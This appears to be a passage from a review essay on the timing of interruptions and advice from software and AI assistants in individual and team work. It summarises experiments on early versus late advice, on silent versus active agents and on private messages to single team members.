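The software helped the timer and button groups in the same way, by making the next moves in the shortest solution. Puzzle progress was similar in all three groups, and the two groups with help used about the same amount of it. People with the timer rated the software's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7 and people with the button rated it 4.1, but the difference was not significant (p = .097). It became significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. Having a timer rather than a button could have affected both help use and progress, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer a timer.

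This experiment comes closer to isolating timing because the help came from the same source. But it varied who started the help rather than how well timed it was. People with the timer waited an average of 7.3 seconds for the software to step in, while people with the button asked for help after an average of 4.7 seconds. The timer group also had to set the number of moves in advance, but the button group could change it during the puzzle.

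Luo and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuang and colleagues in which people evaluating a product's usability received suggestions before, during or after a possible problem. Timing made no significant difference to their overall performance, but they preferred suggestions that came immediately after the problem.

### The same message at a different time

Very few team experiments randomize when a machine interrupts while keeping its message the same. Yan and Gurkan (2023) did so in *It depends on the timing*, with 47 teams of four strangers on video calls. Each team had 15 minutes to rank five energy drinks by likely profit, and each member knew only some of the relevant facts. A chatbot, secretly run by a person, posted three facts at two-minute intervals, starting either at the beginning or halfway through. Like the Puzzle Master, it followed a schedule and didn't answer questions.

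Teams that got the facts early made better decisions, averaging 8.24 on a 0-to-12 scale, compared with 6.54 for the others. The printed test result, F = 38.06 with p = .01, can't be right, because an F that large would give a far smaller p-value. The averages and spreads imply a p-value of about .02, so the difference is still reasonable evidence that timing mattered.

Yan and Gurkan think the chatbot set an example that encouraged people to share what they knew. In the first half, teams that already had the chatbot used more analytical language than teams still waiting for it. In a further analysis of the same teams, *Chatbot Catalysts*, Gurkan and Yan (2023) found that the early messages led to more varied information and more discussion of it. A simpler explanation is that teams that got the messages early had more time to use the three facts. The early chatbot also posted its first fact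 before the discussion began, so that message didn't interrupt anything. Every team had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the late messages helped a little or did harm.

Early advice can also discourage thinking. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two experiments in which teams made predictions with an algorithm's help. Teams were more likely to adopt advice that came early and made better decisions with it, but they put less effort into working out the problem together. When the algorithm was poor, early advice lowered their performance. These results may differ from the energy-drink result because the chatbot supplied facts that teams still had to combine, while the algorithm supplied a prediction they could accept as it was.

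Experiments on individuals show a similar tradeoff. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people who tried to predict game-show contestants' choices relied more on an algorithm's warnings when the warnings came before the video than after it. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin, Ngiam and Tan found that physicians made the most accurate diagnoses when they received AI advice after making their own initial diagnosis. People who receive advice later can compare it with their own judgment.

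Studies of human advisors also don't always find that early advice works best. *Interruptions may actually improve team decision making, claims study* (Workplace Insight, 2017) describes work by Colin Fisher of University College London, who gave decision-making groups the same advice either before they started or during the task. The groups he interrupted valued the advice more, shared more critical information and made better decisions. People may not appreciate advice about avoiding a problem until they have run into it, whereas a missing fact is useful from the start.

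People may not be able to tell which timing worked. In a 1998 experiment by Anita Williams Woolley, summarized on the website Business Psychology, groups that discussed their approach to the task at the midpoint were twice as productive as the weakest groups, whose members thought they had done just as well. The experiment varied both the content and the timing of the discussions, so it doesn't show that the midpoint itself was responsible.

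### One person's pause is not the group's

Results from a single user may not carry over to a group, partly because an interruption can stop everyone. In the rescue example, waiting was the better choice only because the message stopped the whole team. A private message to one of the two drivers would take up one minute of working time instead of five. Speaking at once would then gain five minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for waiting a minute, so the coach should interrupt immediately.

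Good moments to interrupt are also harder to find in a team. If four people work independently and each spends a fifth of the time between steps, all four are between steps only 0.16 percent of the time, or about one second in every ten minutes. People who are talking to one another have more pauses in common, but the pause after one person finishes speaking may be when a teammate wants to reply.

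When someone works alone, a long pause is a fairly good sign that they need help. In the car puzzle, the typical pause before a request for help was longer than about 92 percent of that person's other pauses. In a group, a silent person may be listening, reading or waiting for a teammate. Software that treats silence as a sign of being stuck could interrupt a busy team to help someone who doesn't need it.

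A group may also solve the problem by itself. *ProACT* (2026) proposes that an agent should stay silent when people are making progress or already repairing a misunderstanding. Under the cost-benefit rule, this means the agent should count only the losses that teammates wouldn't prevent themselves. An agent designed for one user would tend to overestimate those losses and speak too often.

Letting the group decide when to ask doesn't remove the problem of timing, because requests may peak when people have the least time to discuss the answers. In a lab experiment with 56 teams (*AI in human teams*, Shaikh and Cruz, 2022), those under time pressure used an intelligent assistant more often and did worse on a creative task. Members of teams with an assistant also interacted less with one another.

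Replacing interruptions with a constant display may not help either. A 2026 press release from Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments in which teams of four saw live measures of their teamwork during a search-and-rescue task. Showing effort, skill use and coordination strategy together did not improve performance. Showing effort alone made performance worse, because teams focused on that number and neglected their strategy.

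Sending information only to the person who needs it seems more promising, especially if it arrives before they ask, as it did with the expert drone pilot. But a private message can leave teammates uninformed. If only one of the two rescue drivers learns of the mistake and turns around, the other may notice it a minute later and turn around too.
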